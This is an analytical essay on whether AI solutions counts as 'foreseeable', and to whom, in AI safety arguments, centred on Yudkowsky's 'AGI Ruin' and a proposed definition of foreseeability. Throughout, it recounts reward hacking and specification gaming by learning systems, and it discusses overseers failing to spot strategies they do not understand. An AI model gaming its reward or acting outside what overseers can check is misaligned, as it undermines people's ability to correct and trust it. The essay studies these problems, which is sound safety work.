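# Foreseeable to Whom? Anticipated and Unanticipated Solutions in Arguments about AI Safety

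## Why the danger of useful AI is said to turn on unforeseen solutions

Some arguments about AI safety start from the fact that AI systems often solve problems in ways their makers did not have in mind. Some writers infer that any AI able to do very large tasks is dangerous, since people cannot prepare for a plan they did not foresee. Others hope to make AI safe by restricting it to plans that people do foresee. Both positions are incomplete without an account of whose foresight matters.

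OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) describes a program that learned to play CoastRunners, a boat-racing video game. The game gives points for hitting targets along the route but none directly for completing the course. OpenAI's researchers assumed that a high score would mean finishing the race. Instead, the program found a lagoon where it could circle and repeatedly knock over three targets, timing each pass so that they had just reappeared. Although its boat caught fire, rammed other boats and went the wrong way along the track, the program scored on average 20 percent more than human players.

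Jack Clark and Dario Amodei called the boat's circling "unexpected behavior" in their account, and given what they had assumed, it was. But it would not surprise a specialist in reward shaping, which means giving a learning program extra points along the way to guide it toward a goal it would rarely reach by luck. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, had already written of "well-known 'bugs'" in the practice and traced some of them to a particular kind of bonus. With their safe kind, every situation has a fixed value, like an altitude, and the program earns the difference when it moves from one situation to another, so a trip that ends where it began earns nothing. Targets that reappear give points on every lap. In 1998, Randløv and Alstrøm had reported a program that was supposed to learn to ride a bicycle toward a goal but rode in loops, collecting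 its bonus each time round. Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues (2020), in *Specification gaming*, later attributed the boat's circling to the same flaw.

The designer says nobody foresaw this, and the specialist says anyone who knew the literature could have. Both can be right, because the designer is describing what one team had in mind in 2016, while the specialist is making a claim about what a well-read person would have answered if the team had asked. Even the designers knew about this kind of failure, though they missed this instance of it. Clark and Amodei present the boat as an example of a general problem they had already treated at length in a research paper.

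### Search, reward and overseers

Much of the literature describes an AI system as searching over possible solutions, where a solution is a way of achieving a task, including the steps taken as well as the result. Arbital's *Unforeseen maximum*, an entry in an online reference work on AI alignment (the effort to make AI systems pursue what people want), formalises this description. A programmer gives the system a criterion U to maximise, such as the game score, but cares about V, such as winning races. Among the policies the programmer thinks of, the set Π_N, the policy π₁ does best on U. The programmer therefore expects a U-maximiser to follow π₁, and is satisfied because π₁ also does well on V.

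The system, though, searches a different set, Π_M. That set contains π₁, and it also contains an option π₀ that the programmer never considered, for which

E(U | π₀) > E(U | π₁)

where E(U | π) is the score that policy π can be expected to earn. The system therefore prefers π₀. If π₀ is poor or harmful by the standard of V, the programmer has a problem. In CoastRunners π₁ is finishing the course and π₀ is circling in the lagoon.

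Someone can find π₀ before any system exists. In a talk at a 2009 conference, the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed that an AI should maximise its gain in compressing the data from its senses, and expected this to lead it to art and science. During the questions afterwards, Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer and researcher on AI risk, suggested that such an AI would do better to build a device that encrypts long, regular streams of ones and zeros and then reveals the key. What had looked like noise would suddenly compress to almost nothing. Schmidhuber had not thought of that option. Arbital can therefore describe such an option as "unforeseen by you" and, a few lines later, list the problem as a "foreseeable difficulty".

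Many AI systems learn by reinforcement: the system acts, receives a number called a reward, and training makes highly rewarded behaviour more likely. *MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025) defines reward hacking as achieving a high reward in a way the designer "would not want if they understood". The definition does not mention foresight, so a hack can be foreseen but not prevented, and an unexpected solution can be welcome. Krakovna and colleagues place unwelcome and welcome surprises on one spectrum. Near the bad end is a simulated robot that was supposed to stack a red Lego block on a blue one. Its reward depended on the height of the red block's underside, so it flipped the block over. Near the good end is Move 37, which the program AlphaGo played against the Go champion Lee Sedol. The move surprised human experts and proved pivotal in the game. The researchers admit that "we don't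 have an objective way to distinguish between them".

Ordinary users as well as laboratories now make complaints of this kind. Reward Hacking in the Wild's *Your AIs don't do what you want. This is really bad* collects 3,607 unverified public reports of misbehaving AI agents. An automatic classifier labelled 217 of them as reward hacking.

The overseer is the person or system that judges an AI's actions during training or use. Farquhar and colleagues say that developers mostly deal with reward hacking by patching, in which somebody notices the bad behaviour and changes the reward so that it no longer favours that behaviour. Patching works only when the overseer can tell that the behaviour is bad. AlphaGo's Move 37 at first looked like a blunder to top players, and no human overseer could have predicted how strong it was. That did no harm, because the rules of Go determine who wins. Where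 the reward may be wrong, a strategy the overseer doesn't understand could be a real discovery or a bad strategy that the reward overrates, and the researchers do not think people can always tell which.

### Yudkowsky's argument in "AGI Ruin"

The best-known argument that unforeseen solutions make useful AI dangerous comes from Yudkowsky (2022). *AGI ruin* lists 43 numbered points about why artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with broad abilities at or above the human level, is likely to kill everyone. Items 5, 7, 28 and 30 make the argument about foresight. They rely on the term "pivotal act", which item 6 introduces for a task large enough to stop anyone else from building an AI that destroys the world. Yudkowsky's usual example is burning all GPUs, the chips on which developers train AI. He offers it as a mild overestimate of how much power a pivotal act would take, and does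 not recommend doing it.

Critch (2022), in *Pivotal outcomes and pivotal processes*, stresses that a pivotal act is a single act, by one person, institution or AI system, that moves humanity off a dangerous path. Critch would rather have many institutions and states bring about the change piece by piece, but also quotes item 7 and agrees with its central claim. The later edition published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), where Yudkowsky works, uses the term "pivotal use" in items 6 and 7 but leaves items 5, 28 and 30 unchanged.

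Item 5 rejects the cautious plan of building only weak AI. A weak system may well be harmless, but somebody will later build a stronger one, and the weak system will not prevent that. Yudkowsky calls this the "safe-but-useless" tradeoff and gives a sponge as an example of something very safe that would not help. Arbital's *Safe but useless* illustrates the tradeoff with scissors. Blades just sharp enough to cut paper can still do some damage, and encasing them in foam rubber makes them safer but unable to cut paper. The same entry imagines a powerful AI sealed off so tightly that its operators learn only whether a given theorem is provable from the standard axioms of set theory, and only after a separate program has verified the proof. They could very likely trust a yes, but nobody knows how to use the knowledge that a theorem is provable to save the world.

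Yudkowsky considers whether some pivotal task might be easy enough for an AI too weak to be dangerous, and concludes in item 7 that "nothing like that exists". If people already knew how to carry out a pivotal act, they could do it now without waiting for AI. Because they do not, they would be relying on a system that can do "things you could not figure out how to do yourself", and he holds that no system that powerful is weak enough to be safe.

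In item 28, Yudkowsky argues that people cannot mentally check every possibility an AI examines, because it is smarter than they are in the domain where they use it. A powerful AI also searches where people do not, so "we can't foresee all its options". This is how Arbital describes the programmer's position, extended here to all of humanity.

In item 30, Yudkowsky argues that any pivotal act people cannot already perform will draw on things the AI has worked out about the world and they have not. At the very least, the AI will know that a certain sequence of actions leads to the outcome they want. People then cannot use their own knowledge to work out everything else the sequence will do. An AI whose actions they could fully trace beforehand would be, he writes, "much weaker than humans in that domain". He concludes that there is no pivotal output that people could check first and then safely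 use. Anyone who thinks checking a solution is much easier than finding one will dispute this.

### The argument in numbered form

Yudkowsky does not set these points out as premises and a conclusion. A reconstruction might run as follows; call it the usefulness-danger argument.

1. Transformative tasks need unforeseen solutions.
2. Nobody can reliably guard against a system that finds unforeseen solutions.
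3. So a transformatively useful system is dangerous.

A transformative task is one big enough to change the course of the world, and Yudkowsky has pivotal acts in mind. Premise 1 draws on items 5, 7 and 30, and premise 2 on items 28 and 30. A system is "dangerous" here if it has the power to do great harm, so that avoiding the harm depends on whether its makers have succeeded in giving it aims that prevent it. Yudkowsky's item 9 compares a pivotal AI to a nuclear core, which stays safe only as long as people actively maintain the properties that keep it from melting down. The argument does not show that the makers will fail, which Yudkowsky argues in other items on the list.

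The reconstruction also makes his wording more uniform than it is. Of the four items, only number 28 uses the word "foresee", and the claim there is that people cannot foresee *all* of the system's options, which is weaker than saying they will fail to foresee the one it takes. Item 7 is about devising a plan, and item 30 is about tracing a plan's effects. Someone can fail at one of these tasks and succeed at another. For example, a chess player may overlook a move but see why it wins as soon as the opponent plays it.

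Premises 1 and 2 of the numbered argument both use the word "unforeseen" without specifying by whom. In premise 1, it most naturally means unforeseen by the people who would otherwise have to do the task themselves. In premise 2, it most naturally means unforeseen by the people who design the safeguards, and possibly by everyone they could consult. The conclusion follows only if both premises are true under the same meaning. Even in the racing game, where only a score was at stake, the boat's designers and the specialist in reward shaping differ over what was unforeseen.

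The opposite argument has the same gap. It holds that an AI is safe because people anticipate the solutions it will use and can guard against them. OpenAI came close to this argument when it suggested training the boat on human demonstrations, because the vast majority of people would try to complete the course and so the program would too. Farquhar and colleagues propose a more careful version. They imagine a spotlight on the strategies that human experts can understand, and observe that AlphaGo strayed outside it. Other researchers try to widen the spotlight by helping overseers judge better. The training method that Farquhar and colleagues propose, MONA, is instead meant to keep the AI inside it, so that the AI learns only those long-range plans that humans predict to be good. They specify that the foresight that counts is that of the overseer who approves each step. They do not claim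 that the method makes an AI safe in every respect, and they accept that an AI trained this way will also miss excellent strategies that nobody understands.

Both arguments therefore need a specified assessor, meaning a person or group with stated knowledge, time and tools whose foresight is in question. They also need a definition of "foresee", which can mean four different things. A solution is *expected* if the assessor listed or predicted it before the system ran. It is *foreseeable* if the assessor would probably have listed it if asked, whether or not anyone did ask. It is *conceivable* if some human, given stated time and knowledge, could form the idea and see why it might work. A thirteenth-century engineer could not do this with Yudkowsky's example of an air conditioner. A solution is *recognisable* if the assessor can tell that it works when shown the solution by itself, with an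 explanation, or with its results.

A recent case shows how these meanings differ. On November 20, 2026, Levent Alpöge, who works at Anthropic, published a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that the company's AI models had produced. The conjecture dates from 1859 and was perhaps the most famous open problem in mathematics. At dinner the night before, someone had asked the computer scientist Scott Aaronson whether an AI proof was still several years off, and he had answered that one could no longer be sure of such things. *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis* (Aaronson 2026) reports that the proof fills 17.4 million lines of Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. *AI Just Cracked the Hardest Problem in Mathematics. It Will Change Everything* (Romero 2026) reports that it has passed several independent checks. Alpöge also tried to produce a version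 for human readers, but he called the result an "unreadable travesty of slop" and gave up after more than 250,000 pages.

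## What must be specified before a solution counts as foreseeable

Whether anyone could have foreseen the proof of the Riemann hypothesis depends on how much detail the description includes. Aaronson had not ruled out that a proof would be found, but nobody could have written out its exact text in advance. The general method falls between these two levels of detail, and an expert might or might not have named it.

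Whether a solution is foreseeable, like whether an object is visible, depends on the observer and their tools. Almost no one can see Jupiter's four largest moons without a telescope, but they are easy to see with one. Anyone who calls a solution foreseeable therefore has to say to whom, with what knowledge, tools and time, at what level of description, and with what probability.

### A definition with places to fill

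No standard definition covers all of these, so the following one is new. Choose an assessor with stated knowledge, time and tools, and choose a level of description. Ask the assessor to list ways of achieving the task. Let

F = P(the assessor lists a description that the solution satisfies)

The solution is foreseeable to that assessor if F ≥ t, where t is a threshold between 0 and 1.

Under the definition, foreseeing a solution means listing it as a possibility, even without predicting that it will occur. A homeowner who lists the back window as a way into the house has foreseen a burglary through it, even if they thought the front door was more likely. Someone who designs safeguards mostly needs this list of possibilities.

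The closest published measure is in *Predictable Artificial Intelligence* (2023), which defines unpredictability as the smallest average error that any predictor in a given family can achieve with a fixed budget of data, memory and computing power. The paper gives an example of six imaginary self-driving systems that each succeed on 62.5 percent of journeys. One system's failures depend on how winding the road is and another's on fog, so a simple formula with one input predicts either of them well. Two more need a formula with both inputs, and the last two seem to be systems that formulas of this kind cannot predict. Giving a predictor a second input can therefore make some of the systems predictable without changing how they drive.

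These predictors forecast whether a car will arrive safely, not how it will drive. *PredictaBoard* (2025), a benchmark for forecasting the mistakes of language models, uses the word "assessor" for a function that takes a question and returns the probability that the model will answer it correctly. Such a function could predict correctness very well without containing any information about what the model will answer. An assessor, as this report uses the word, has to come up with solutions.

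When the assessor is a group, we must also specify how to combine its members' answers. Suppose that each of twenty specialists has an independent 10 percent chance of listing some trick. For a specialist picked at random, F is 0.1. If the twenty pool their lists, F is 1 − 0.9²⁰, or about 0.88. If t is one half, the trick is foreseeable to the panel but not to a typical specialist. People with the same training tend to miss the same things, so a real panel would gain less from pooling. In patent law, the assessor is a hypothetical person of ordinary skill in the field. For liability, *Predictable Artificial Intelligence* proposes asking whether harm was predictable "by any available and conceivable diligent method", regardless of what the designers themselves could predict.

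An experiment with chess grandmasters shows the effect of knowledge. In *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023) extracted ideas from AlphaZero, a program that learned chess by playing against itself, and chose positions that illustrated them. Four grandmasters first looked for the best move in these positions unaided. They then studied AlphaZero's moves and calculations for the same positions, and afterwards tried new positions built on the same ideas. The four matched AlphaZero's choice in 0, 33, 25 and 38 percent of positions before studying, and in 42, 58, 42 and 44 percent after.

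The percentages are consistent with tests of only 12 or 16 positions, so the fourth player's gain amounts to a single position, and the researchers warn that the puzzles may have varied in difficulty. But the scoring also undercounts foresight as just defined, because it leaves out moves that players listed but did not choose. In the final round, players often mentioned AlphaZero's move in their written comments and then chose a different one, which the researchers counted as a miss.

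Enough time or the right tools can make foresight trivial. A reader commenting on Arbital's *Vinge's Principle* points out that someone could in principle work out the exact moves of Deep Blue, the IBM chess program that beat world champion Garry Kasparov in the 1990s, by doing all its computations on paper. An assessor with a copy of the system can run it and "foresee" everything, but only because the system has already produced the solution. Anyone who allows the assessor a copy should therefore say so.

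Whether a solution was foreseen depends on the level of description. In a difficult position, one of the grandmasters chose the same pawn move as AlphaZero, but AlphaZero's analysis went on to a queen move of which the player said "it didn't occur to me". The player had foreseen the pawn move but only part of the plan. An assessor who writes "the program will make a legal move" is always right, and so is one who lists every legal move. To count as foresight, a list of predictions must be short enough, and its descriptions narrow enough, to exclude most of what the system could do.

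The threshold t matters most when F is near the middle of its range. If F is 0.6, a critic who sets t at 0.5 can say that the designers should have foreseen the solution, while a designer who sets t at 0.9 can say that nobody could be expected to. Someone who relies on the list for safety needs a high t, because an assessor who would miss the danger two times in five offers little protection. Estimating F takes experiments with people who have not yet seen the solution, because hindsight is a poor guide.

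Recognition needs its own definition, because the assessor starts from the solution instead of the task. Let

R = P(the assessor judges that the solution works, when shown it)

An assessor who accepts every solution has an R of 1, so a high R counts as recognition only if the assessor also rejects most solutions that fail. What the assessor sees also matters. In one of the chess positions, AlphaZero moved a bishop to g5 to provoke a pawn advance that would weaken Black. The grandmaster had moved the bishop to e3, a natural developing move, but called AlphaZero's choice "clever" after reading its calculations.

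Yudkowsky (2015), in *Cognitive uncontainability*, describes a harder case. Someone trying to cool a house in the eleventh century might well understand a proposal to run river water over nearby surfaces. They would not recognise a sketch of an air conditioner as a solution, because they lack the facts that explain why it works. Yudkowsky stipulates that nobody explains the machine or switches it on. If somebody did switch it on, the same person would feel the cold air and recognise that the machine cools the house.

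### Knowing the outcome but not the means

A person can be nearly certain of an outcome and have no idea how it will come about. Yudkowsky's essay *Belief in Intelligence* starts with a puzzle about a chess game between Kasparov and a lesser grandmaster, Mr. G. Yudkowsky is too weak a player to tell the two apart by their moves, and in any given position he would guess "the best move" for either of them. He still believes that Kasparov is the better player, and he explains this belief as expecting the game to end in one of the very many positions in which Kasparov has won.

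In his other example, a friend drives him to the airport through a city unfamiliar to him. He cannot predict the turns, but he is confident enough of arriving to get into the car. For that confidence, he needs to know that the friend wants him to catch the flight, plans well enough to get there, and knows the city. He does not even need to know where the trip starts.

A reader of the essay objected that none of this is strange. Anyone who sets a thermostat to 20°C can predict the room's temperature indefinitely without knowing when the heating will come on, which depends on unpredictable weather and visitors. The reader wrote that all control systems work this way, as do people who pursue goals. The objection makes such predictions less mysterious but doesn't refute the main point. It also shows how little someone claims by predicting an outcome, since a faulty gas heater can hold a room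 at 20°C while filling it with carbon monoxide.

The racing boat fits the pattern because it scored highly, as its designers intended, by means they had not expected. Yudkowsky can predict Kasparov's result because he knows what counts as winning. But the designers of an AI system that learned its aims in training may know what they rewarded and still be wrong about which outcomes those rewards favour.

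*Predictable Artificial Intelligence* defends forecasting outcomes because people want AI systems to produce things they could not produce themselves, which makes it impractical, and perhaps undesirable, to anticipate every step. The forecast outcome can include safety, as in "the car arrives and nobody is hurt", which is a fair reply to the heater example. But such a forecast has to rest on evidence, usually a record of how similar systems did on similar tasks, and no system has yet attempted the tasks in Yudkowsky's argument.

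### Predicting a better player

The science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge tried to write about an intelligence greater than any human's. The editor John Campbell rejected the story, saying, "Sorry—you can't write this story. Neither can anyone else." Arbital's *Vingean uncertainty* explains the difficulty using the chess computer Deep Blue. Anyone who could predict every move Deep Blue would make could play as well as Deep Blue by making those moves. Its programmers could not play that well, so they could not predict all its moves. They did know that its moves would be aimed at winning, and the stronger they made it, the more confident they could be that it would win.

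In *Unpredictability of AI*, Yampolskiy (2019) argues by contradiction that a person cannot accurately predict the decisions of a superintelligence, meaning a system smarter than any person. Someone who could predict those decisions could also make them, and would therefore be as smart as the superintelligence, which contradicts the definition.

The argument is sound, but it rules out only predicting *every* move, which is a narrower claim than a phrase like "the unpredictability of AI" suggests. A club player can foresee many of a champion's moves, such as an obvious recapture, and still lose. Someone who predicts each move with 90 percent accuracy has only about a 1.5 percent chance of predicting 40 in a row, and one missed move can decide the game. Yampolskiy accepts this limit. He claims only that predicting "precisely and consistently" is impossible, and allows that people can do better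 than chance or predict behaviour in broad outline.

The argument is also about forecasts rather than lists. A player might list five candidate moves at every turn and always include the champion's choice. That player has foreseen every move the champion makes, in the sense defined above, but still does not know which one to play. So a system can be better than its assessors at choosing among solutions even if they would list every solution it uses. Showing that a powerful AI's solutions will be missing from everyone's list requires the further claim that the task allows far more possibilities than people can survey. That claim is plausible for most real-world tasks, but it does not follow from the AI being smarter.

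Arbital sets two conditions: the assessor must work without machine aid, and the domain must be too complicated for perfect play. In noughts and crosses, a person who knows the basic strategy can play perfectly, so a superior intelligence could not play better. Yudkowsky warns that this holds only if the game is closed, because a program that could turn its circuits into a radio transmitter might reach the internet and pay a bystander to punch its opponent.

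Unpredictability also does not prove superior intelligence. A system that is less competent than people overall can still surprise them by searching where they find it hard to look, and Yudkowsky thinks most anecdotes about surprising algorithms fit this description. Arbital makes a related point with an imaginary chess player, RandomBlue, which picks each move at random using the probabilities that an onlooker would assign to Deep Blue's moves. The onlooker's predictions for each move are therefore the same for both players. But when Deep Blue makes a move that its opponent thought unlikely, the opponent should expect to do worse than before, because Deep Blue has probably seen something good, whereas the same move from RandomBlue is probably a blunder. How an overseer should interpret a surprise therefore depends on what they already believe about the system, which is little help if they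 do not know whether to trust it.

People can also rule out a whole class of solutions without listing any member of it. A novice facing a strong chess program cannot imagine everything it might do on the board, but knows that it will not knock the board over. Yampolskiy quotes a more general example, in which known chemistry gives good reason to think that even an arbitrarily smart agent could not turn lead into gold with ordinary, non-radioactive reagents. Item 28 of Yudkowsky's list, that people cannot foresee all of an AI's options, is compatible with this kind of foresight. Ruling out a class can protect people from a great deal, as long as the AI really cannot do what they have ruled out.

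### New to a person and new to history

Research on human creativity has dealt with a similar ambiguity for decades. In the National Humanities Center's *Can computer models help us to understand human creativity?*, Margaret Boden, a philosopher of cognitive science, distinguishes two kinds of creativity. Psychological creativity, or P-creativity, means coming up with a surprising and valuable idea that is new to the person who has it, even if it has been in textbooks for years. Historical creativity, or H-creativity, means that as far as anyone knows, nobody has had the idea before. Every H-creative idea is also P-creative, since an idea nobody has had before is new to the person who comes up with it.

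The boat's circling was new to its designers, but the flaw behind it had already appeared in Randløv and Alstrøm's bicycle. Even a solution that is historically new can be foreseeable. If two thirty-digit numbers are picked at random, almost certainly nobody has ever added them, but any patient schoolchild would give the sum if asked. (Boden would not call the sum creative, because it surprises no one.) Foreseeability depends on whether a particular assessor would think of the solution, not on whether anybody already has.

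Boden also distinguishes three kinds of surprise. An idea may be merely unlikely, like an outsider winning the Derby. It may fit a style of thinking that people already have, though they hadn't noticed the possibility. Or it may seem impossible, because nobody could have had it without first changing the style of thinking. She calls finding an unnoticed possibility exploratory creativity and changing the style transformational creativity.

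This suggests which place in the definition matters for a given solution. If the solution lies within rules the assessor already knows, as an overlooked chess move does, more time or a faster computer should raise F. If the solution depends on concepts the assessor does not have, another week of thinking may not raise it at all. The computer scientist Alan Bundy, commenting on Boden's essay, doubts that the distinction is so sharp. He compares players who look for new tactics within the rules of rugby with the board that revises the rules. The board changes what players can do, but it is also searching through possible rules for ones that make the game safe and worth watching. On Bundy's view, an assessor who is used to thinking about the rules themselves could reach some transformational ideas by searching longer.

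### Scoring originality and surprise

The psychologist Dean Simonton gives creativity a formula. In Simonton (2021), *Scientific Creativity*, the creativity of an idea is

c = (1 − p) · u · (1 − v)

where all three quantities run from 0 to 1. The probability that the person produces the idea at the outset is p. The idea's usefulness in the end is u, and v is how well the person knew beforehand how useful it would be. An idea scores highly if it was unlikely to occur to the person, works well, and was not already known to work. Because the formula multiplies, a zero in any factor makes the score zero, so an ingenious perpetual motion machine earns nothing.

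Simonton's worked example is an idea with p = 0.2 (the person might come up with it eventually), u = 0.8 (it meets most of the requirements) and v = 0.5 (the person can make an educated guess that it will). The score is 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.32. For a better-informed assessor who would very probably think of the same idea and is nearly sure it works, p and v are both 0.9. The idea is just as useful, so u stays at 0.8, but the score falls to 0.1 × 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.008, a fortieth of what it was.

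That second calculation applies p and v to an onlooker, which goes beyond Simonton, who defines them by the experience of the person solving the problem and sets aside what other scientists later think. Applied this way, p corresponds closely to F, the chance of listing the solution. The match between v and recognition is looser, because v is also high when a person knows that an idea is useless, whereas recognition means judging that the idea works.

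The combined score hides too much here, because two onlookers can get the same score for different reasons. Take a solution with u = 0.8. The first onlooker would probably not think of it (p = 0.2) but knows very well that it would work (v = 0.9). The second would almost certainly think of it (p = 0.9) but has little idea whether it would work (v = 0.2). Both get a score of 0.064. To protect against a harmful trick, the first onlooker needs somebody to mention it, and the second needs a test or a demonstration. Simonton calls the first pattern irrational suppression, since people who know that an idea is useful ought to be trying it. For an onlooker it need not be irrational, because many good ideas are obvious only after somebody else has had them.

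Simonton refers to a more mathematical treatment by Tsao, Ting and Johnson, who measure surprise as a change in belief about an idea's usefulness. Before anyone tests the idea, informed opinion puts its usefulness at some average value, with a spread that reflects how unsure people are. After the test the average moves. Surprise is the size of that move relative to the earlier uncertainty:

s = |mean after − mean before| / (√2 × spread before)

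Suppose people rated an idea's usefulness at 0.2 and a test raises the rating to 0.8. If the earlier spread was 0.3, the shock, s, is about 1.4. If people had been more confident, with a spread of 0.1, s is about 4.2. Confident disbelief produces the largest shocks, as when geologists came to accept continental drift decades after Alfred Wegener proposed it in 1912.

Wegener's case also shows why being surprised that a solution works differs from failing to foresee it. Geologists knew of his idea for decades and doubted it. Someone can also fail to think of a solution but have no doubt about it once they hear it. Tsao, Ting and Johnson give the trick attributed to the young Gauss for adding the numbers from 1 to 100, which is to pair 1 with 100, 2 with 99 and so on, and multiply 101 by 50. Few people would list it unprompted, but almost everyone sees at once that it works. An assessor's surprise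 at a solution's success is therefore weak evidence about whether they would have listed it.

### Which senses entail which

Once the places are filled in, we can check how the four senses introduced earlier (expected, foreseeable, conceivable and recognisable) depend on one another. In the comparisons below, the assessor and the level of description stay fixed.

| From | To | Does it follow? |
|---|---|---|
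| Expected | Foreseeable | No. The assessor may have listed the solution by a fluke that would rarely recur. |
| Foreseeable | Expected | No. Perhaps nobody asked. |
| Expected or foreseeable | Conceivable | Yes, if the assessor is an unaided human who sees why the idea might work. |
| Conceivable | Foreseeable | No. It may take a different person, or far more time. |
| Foreseeable | Recognisable | No. People list ideas that they wrongly believe will fail. |
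| Recognisable | Foreseeable | No. The grandmaster who admired the bishop move had not found it. |
| Recognisable from results | Conceivable | No. The eleventh-century householder can feel the cold without being able to see why the machine works. |
| Conceivable | Recognisable | No. One person may see why a solution works while the assessor cannot. |

The one entailment that holds requires the assessor to understand the solution and see a reason for it. Otherwise, an assessor who consults an AI might list a solution that no human understands, or one who guesses blindly might name a solution without seeing any reason for it. The entailment also requires allowing at least as much time and knowledge for conceiving the idea as the assessor had.

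If no human could conceive of a solution, then no unaided human will list it with any understanding of why it might work. But the fact that a design team missed a solution doesn't show that people cannot conceive of it.

The dependence between levels of description is simpler. Someone who would list the exact steps of a solution has also listed its method and outcome, but someone else might list the outcome without knowing the steps, just as a passenger can know that the car is going to the airport without knowing the next turn.

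## What a system's designers expected

Whether the designers expected a solution is the easiest of the four senses to check, because it depends only on what they wrote down before they ran the system. It does not depend on how hard the solution was to think of, so if a team writes nothing down, every solution counts as unexpected, however obvious.

A solution may be missing from the designers' list of expected solutions because they never considered it, ruled it out, or considered it without writing it down. Digital evolution supplies clear examples. A program scores many candidate designs, copies the best ones with random changes, and repeats this over many generations. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018) collects 32 accounts of surprises from researchers in the field.

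In work published in 1994, Karl Sims evolved simulated creatures made of connected blocks and scored them on their average speed over ten seconds. He hoped for limbs or snake-like movements. Instead, he got tall, rigid creatures that fell over, some of which somersaulted to keep moving. He had apparently never considered falling as a way to travel. A physicist might well have guessed it if asked how a body without working legs could move fast for ten seconds, though Lehman and colleagues warn that such solutions look more obvious afterwards.

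Knowing about one loophole does not always help a designer foresee the next. Peter Krčah, who built on Sims's work, wanted creatures that jumped, and scored them on how high their centre of gravity rose. Some grew into towers instead. Krčah then changed the score to the height reached by whichever block had started nearest the ground. To his surprise, evolution produced creatures like a heavy head on a long pole, which kicked off and flipped over so that the foot of the pole ended up in the air.

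Another team wrongly ruled out a solution. They wanted a six-legged robot to have many gaits to fall back on if it broke a leg, so they had a program search for the fastest gait for every combination of how long each foot spent on the ground. In one combination, no foot ever touched the ground. The team thought the robot couldn't walk that way, but in simulation it flipped onto its back and walked on its elbows. An outsider asked how a robot could move without using its feet would probably have suggested crawling on some other part of its body.

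Wrongly ruling out a solution is an easier mistake to prevent than never thinking of it, because designers who rule something out usually have a reason that a colleague can challenge.

### Lovelace's objection and Turing's reply

Designers can also consider a possibility and not write it down. Alan Turing, the mathematician who helped found computer science, admitted to doing this. He might guess that two points in a machine had the same voltage, proceed on that assumption, and forget it before the result surprised him.

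In 1950, Turing replied to an objection he drew from Ada Lovelace's 1843 notes on the Analytical Engine, a general-purpose mechanical computer that Charles Babbage designed but never finished. Lovelace wrote that the machine "has no pretensions to originate anything" and could do only what people knew how to order it to do. Turing considered one version of the objection, that a machine can never surprise people, and answered that machines often surprised him. He attributed this version to the false assumption that anyone who knows a fact immediately knows everything that follows from it. A programmer can know every line of a program without knowing what the lines will do together. For many programs, as Lehman and colleagues point out, nobody can predict the outcome without running them.

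Delacroix (2021), in *Computing Machinery, Surprise and Originality*, objects that Lovelace never mentioned surprise. A rainbow can surprise someone without originating anything, and a friend's original theorem may surprise nobody who knows the friend. Delacroix distinguishes three ways to think about originality:

- A third-person account looks at the output and asks whether anyone could have anticipated it. Turing took this view in a 1951 broadcast, when he said he would be inclined to credit a machine with originating something if it did something interesting that "we had not anticipated".
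- A first-person account asks what drives someone to try to be original, such as a need to challenge the norms they grew up with.
- A second-person account looks at the relation between a creator and an audience. The creator has to challenge what people expect while remaining intelligible to them, or nobody will take the idea further.

Designers' expectations belong entirely to the third-person account, and they reveal as much about the designers as about the system. Delacroix observes that a toddler is not original just because an attentive mother cannot anticipate everything the child does.

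For safety, Delacroix's distinction between trivial and non-trivial surprises is more useful. Trivial surprises arise because people can store and process only so much information. Non-trivial ones make people revise their understanding, as Go experts did after AlphaGo's Move 37. Turing's voltage was a trivial surprise because he could correct the number and carry on. The elbow-walking robot was less trivial because it overturned a belief about what the robot could do. After a surprise like that, designers should doubt the rest of their list of expected solutions, since the same belief may have kept other solutions off it.

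### Explaining an output afterwards

*Creativity, the Turing Test, and the (Better) Lovelace Test* (Bringsjord, Bello and Ferrucci, 2001) proposed a stricter standard than surprise. As *The Lovelace 2.0 Test of Artificial Creativity and Intelligence* (Riedl, 2014) states it, a system passes if it produces some output through a process it can repeat, which excludes a fluke hardware error, and if its designer, or someone with the designer's knowledge and resources, cannot explain how it produced that output.

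The second condition deals with lucky accidents. *The Lovelace Test Responds*, a blog post, quotes an example in which a malfunctioning car-assembly robot attaches a spare tyre to a bumper. Some designers see the result as the beginnings of a new kind of car, but nobody would credit the robot with inventing it.

Bringsjord and his co-authors thought Turing's reply to Lovelace was "mysterious" at best and "incompetent" at worst, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Turing Test*. They argued that computers do things people did not intend because people are careless or not clever enough, and that this does not amount to originating anything. *The Turing Test* replies that people originate something in nearly every conversation by producing new sentences that suit the occasion, and that computers might do the same. This reply defends the possibility of machine originality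 but does not refute the complaint that a surprise may reveal only the designer's carelessness.

The test is also separate from whether the designers expected an output. Sims did not expect his creatures to fall over, but the explanation was simple once he saw them. Conversely, a designer may expect a system to solve a problem and be unable to explain how it did. The third condition concerns what anyone with the designer's knowledge and resources could do, rather than what one team expected.

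Riedl reports that critics consider the test unbeatable because anyone able to build a system could explain its output given enough time. One of the digital evolution cases suggests that a very simple system might come close to passing. Adrian Thompson evolved a circuit on a reconfigurable chip whose only function was to tell a high-frequency signal from a lower one. After 5,000 generations it did so perfectly. When Thompson disabled the parts of the chip that had no connection to the main circuit, performance got worse. The circuit apparently relied on a subtle electromagnetic effect between unconnected parts, and it worked only on that chip and at the laboratory's temperature. Under the fuller wording of the test in *Creativity and Machine Learning* (2021), the designer must explain the output by appeal to the system's architecture, knowledge base and core functions. An effect between unconnected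 parts arguably belongs to none of these.

Surprising its designers is therefore weak evidence that a system is highly capable. Yudkowsky's remark that most anecdotes about surprising algorithms involve systems less competent than people fits all of these cases. Suppose that a highly capable system surprises its designers on 90 percent of projects and a weak one on 60 percent. Someone who gave a new system a 10 percent chance of being highly capable should raise that to only about 14 percent after one surprise. Nobody knows the real rates. Lehman and colleagues selected a "greatest hits" collection of anecdotes from 90 submissions, and they suggest a survey to find out how often such surprises happen.

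A surprise about whether a system can do a task is better evidence than a surprise about how the system does it. Riedl's replacement for the Lovelace Test relies on this. A human evaluator asks the system for something like a story that meets certain requirements, then adds another requirement each round until the system fails. A sceptical evaluator will pick requirements they expect the system to miss, so each success counts against a specific doubt about its ability.

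### Who counts as the designer

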